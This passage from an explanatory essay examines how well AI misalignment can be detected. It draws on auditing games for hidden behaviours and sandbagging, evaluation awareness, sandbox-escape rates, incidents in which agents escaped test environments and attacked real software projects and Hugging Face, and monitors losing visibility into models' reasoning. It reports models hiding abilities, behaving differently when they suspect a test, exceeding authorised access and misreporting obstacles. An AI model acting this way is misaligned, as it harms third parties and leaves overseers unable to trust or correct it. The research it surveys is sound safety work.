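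Hubinger also worries that a misaligned model could do lasting damage without taking over anything. If developers used it to design its successor, it could align the successor to its own aims instead of the developers'. Using several AIs as checks would help less if they shared faults. A reader of Leike's essay argued that science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, while automated researchers based on one model, or a few closely related ones, would tend to make the same mistakes. Employers that share a hiring algorithm face a similar problem.

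Finally, Hubinger thinks it quite possible that developers will be able to tell reliably that a model is misaligned and still have no good way to fix it. They could train the model against the detection method, but the model might learn to evade detection while remaining misaligned.

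## How the argument fares in tests of current AI models

The argument's easiest premise to confirm is that investigators can put an AI in any situation they like and repeat the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, when the model attacked a real software project. AISI later recreated the situation in a simulation, ran the model through it again and separately asked it about the limits of its task. The evidence on the other premises is more mixed.

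### Looking for an unknown fault

An auditor looking for bias in hiring knows in advance which groups to compare, because US law bars employers from discriminating on characteristics that include race, sex, religion, national origin, age and disability. The auditor may still miss a cue such as dialect, but knows whom the bias might hurt. Nobody has a comparable list of the aims that an AI might have picked up by mistake.

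Researchers study this problem by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. In a 2025 exercise run by Anthropic, teams looked for a hidden objective. Sam Marks, who worked on that exercise, has since co-written two more tests.

One of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 versions of a language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The models were also trained not to confess. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the results for some of the tools, with 16 audits of each model.

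| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus an edit to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus records of the model's behaviour in an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

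Even with the best tool, the auditor missed the behaviour in 42% of audits. That tool exposed the behaviour more than 80% of the time when the model had learned it from documents describing it, but only about 31% of the time, as estimated from the published averages, when the model had learned it from example conversations. It is unclear which group a model that became misaligned by accident would resemble.

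How often the auditor found a fault also depended on the tool it used. It noticed that a model deferred too much to its users in 17 of 64 audits when it used ordinary conversation, and in 41 when it used the safety test records. Conversation alone worked better for finding an unusual concern about animal welfare, with 60 successes to 37 using the records.

These results weaken the case that white-box access makes AI easy to inspect. The five white-box tools helped with some of the models trained on documents, made almost no difference to those trained on conversations, and did worse overall than the best black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes neglected a useful tool, or got good evidence from it but failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable auditor might do better, since Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But this auditor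 also had an advantage over real auditors, because it knew that every model had a fault and could guess wrongly nine times without penalty.

The other test, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), penalised false accusations. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The earlier Anthropic exercise had no models like these three.

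A second team then had 160 person-hours to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. It classified one correctly, identifying one of the two sandbaggers but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average.

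Five models are too few to estimate how often such audits fail, and the first team was deliberately hiding faults from the auditors, which most developers will not face from their colleagues. Taylor and colleagues also point out that a model that worked out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas these models were directly trained to underperform. In a practice round with simpler models, ordinary questioning mostly worked.

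Auditors can also learn from an accident which question to ask. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists section headings from Anthropic's November safety assessment, including ones on escapes from test environments and publishing harmful content to public software registries. Both are close to what had gone wrong that summer. Safety testing works this way in many industries, and it is good enough if people can recover from the first accident of each kind.

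### Models that recognise a test

Many current language models can often detect that they are probably being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, which a program that only scores job applicants lacks.

Some products were designed to detect tests before language models existed. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

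Volkswagen's engineers wrote that switch deliberately, and an investigator who obtained the code could find it. A language model can learn what tests look like from its training, without anyone programming it to. Recognising a test is harmless by itself. A car that detected the test but ran its pollution controls the same way everywhere would have been legal. Auditors therefore need to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

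Several measurements suggest that awareness of being tested is now common, though their methods differ too much to combine them into one trend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its testing of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one such test, a pre-release version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

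A careful model might routinely consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is. Anthropic uses a stricter measure that looks for an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that threshold for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

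The usual worry is that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more aware of tests than its predecessors. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, this made it hard for researchers to tell whether the model was aligned or only behaved well when it guessed that someone was watching. People also behave differently when they are watched, as the basketball referees did when their bias faded after newspapers reported it.

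But the attack during AISI's testing suggests that awareness can also make a model behave worse. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person maintaining it. No real-world harm followed.

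When AISI replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were only simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, do not accept this as an excuse, because the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

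A model can also wrongly believe it is being tested because someone told it so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Each time, the evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Training models to ignore the possibility of a test would not have prevented these accidents. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic comes closer to a remedy by asking the model to "behave as if the consequences may be real".

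One of the main advantages of software in Mullainathan's comparison is that auditing it needs no stealth. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, takes that advantage away. An auditor of a current language model may have to disguise the tests, and the model has been trained on a great deal of text about how researchers run them. The auditor can still try thousands of disguises, which would be impossible with an employer.

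### Whether corrections hold

Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that when Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1%.

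O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe what appears to be the same test. The model gets a routine task and a flawed sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they do much less there than earlier models did. The problem is therefore still common if looking outside counts as misconduct, but nearly gone if only using what is there counts.

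Evaluation awareness makes the fall from 39% to 3.1% harder to interpret. Let *a* be the share of scenarios that the model takes for tests, *t* its rate of misconduct in those scenarios and *r* its rate in the scenarios it takes for real. The evaluator sees only the combination:

observed rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Suppose a model judges 90% of the scenarios to be tests. That percentage is invented, but with it, all three models below would produce the published figure.

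| | Misconduct when it suspects a test | Misconduct when it does not | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same either way | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Behaves well only when it suspects a test | 0% | 31% | 3.1% |
| Misbehaves only when it suspects a test | 3.4% | 0% | 3.1% |

The second model would be almost as bad in real use as Mythos 5 was in the test, and the third would be harmless. The more reliably a model recognises tests, the less we can infer from the observed rate. If *a* is 50%, *r* can be at most 6.2%, but if *a* is 97%, *r* can have any value.

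The second and third rows are extremes, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 resembles either. Opus 5.5 did about as well in the sandbox test, at 3.3%, despite scoring lower on Anthropic's measure of evaluation awareness. This is weak evidence that awareness does not explain the whole improvement. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators replayed the July attack, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

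Researchers could narrow this down by editing a model's internal signal that it is in a test, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race, and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. They could also study the model in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with the cars. Volkswagen first responded to those researchers' findings with a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulator then tested the repaired cars on the road and found that the recall had not worked.

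Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of real use inside the company caught the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish a user's task rather than for any aim of its own. This is reassuring, but the rate can't be compared with the 3.1% because the sandbox test gives the model a reason to get around restrictions every time, while most office work gives it none.

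According to the same document, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, a model released between them. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more likely than recent models to lie when an operator instructed it to and the harm seemed small.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports a similar result. The two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to tell the user when an obstacle, such as a missing file, had stopped them from doing the job. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product made these omissions much rarer. Rohin Shah's point that changing a model can make it worse at meeting one of its many other requirements seems to apply to safety requirements too. Similarly,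 training removed social bias from answers to direct questions but left it in judgments about dialect.

A company can make some corrections without retraining the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and having a separate system check its actions before they ran. Measures like these cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%, though only the third does not depend on the model's cooperation.

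More surprisingly, the sandbagging game showed that a fault can be easier to remove than to find. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought both sandbagging models up to their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to measure ability accurately can train every model this way without ever learning which ones had been sandbagging. This is the reverse of Hubinger's fear that developers will detect misalignment and be unable to fix it.

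However, the technique needs correct answers to train on, and the researchers used tests that have them. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password trained into it may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals.

### Whether owners act, and act in time

In at least one clear case, a leading developer found a fault through alignment tests before customers did, and held the model back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards, and the *Wall Street Journal* described problems with deception and with staying inside authorised tasks.

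Withholding a product does not protect anyone from what a model does inside the company, though, and the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in an August investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluators would score them.

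That is a petty motive compared with the ones Soares worries about, and people investigated the incident and went on to train new models. But no test had enabled them to prevent the misconduct, and they learned of it only after it had reached another company's systems.

Anthropic's own tests had not predicted the attack during AISI's testing either. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to an earlier model's. The company rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in the system card (Anthropic, 2026). The attack came the next month. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating for the newer Mythos 5.1 to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents. The June assessment may still have been accurate, since a model can behave well in most situations and badly in an unusual one,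 but the good average result was a poor guide to whether a serious failure would occur.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. Anthropic came across that group in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

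No bank or police force could search its employees' conduct this thoroughly, and the search supports Kleinberg and colleagues' view that stored records are valuable. But it took about seven months for anyone to look in the right place in those records, much as the program at St George's ran for years. Using one Claude model to check others also risks a shared blind spot, although the second search found every incident people already knew about.

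Outsiders still see only what the owner agrees to show them. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, which caused concern in the British government. Two months later, AISI was able to test Mythos 5.2 before release. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk assessment, its reviewers worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could block or redact their review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic redacted nothing, that they did not change their conclusions, and that they expect different terms in future. Pymetrics, by contrast, gave up any veto over the research on its hiring records.

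The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. If the suit succeeds, developers will have a financial reason to catch such behaviour earlier.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), the developer Anthropic claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of experience with earlier models and the alignment tests. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company's safety decisions, tentatively agreed in November that the risk from Mythos 5.2 was low.

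If tests before release are inconclusive, developers will have to rely more on monitoring models in use. The Institute for Security and Technology draws this conclusion from Mythos Preview, and recommends releasing models in stages, collecting live data and requiring developers to renew their authorisation. A common way to monitor a model is to have another AI review the model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works.

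Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested before was about six minutes. When a model can solve more without writing its reasoning down, a monitor has less to read, which makes Leike's "easy mode" harder to rely on. In a simulation, recent models also got past a monitor more often than earlier ones, although the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

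In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but has seen no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.
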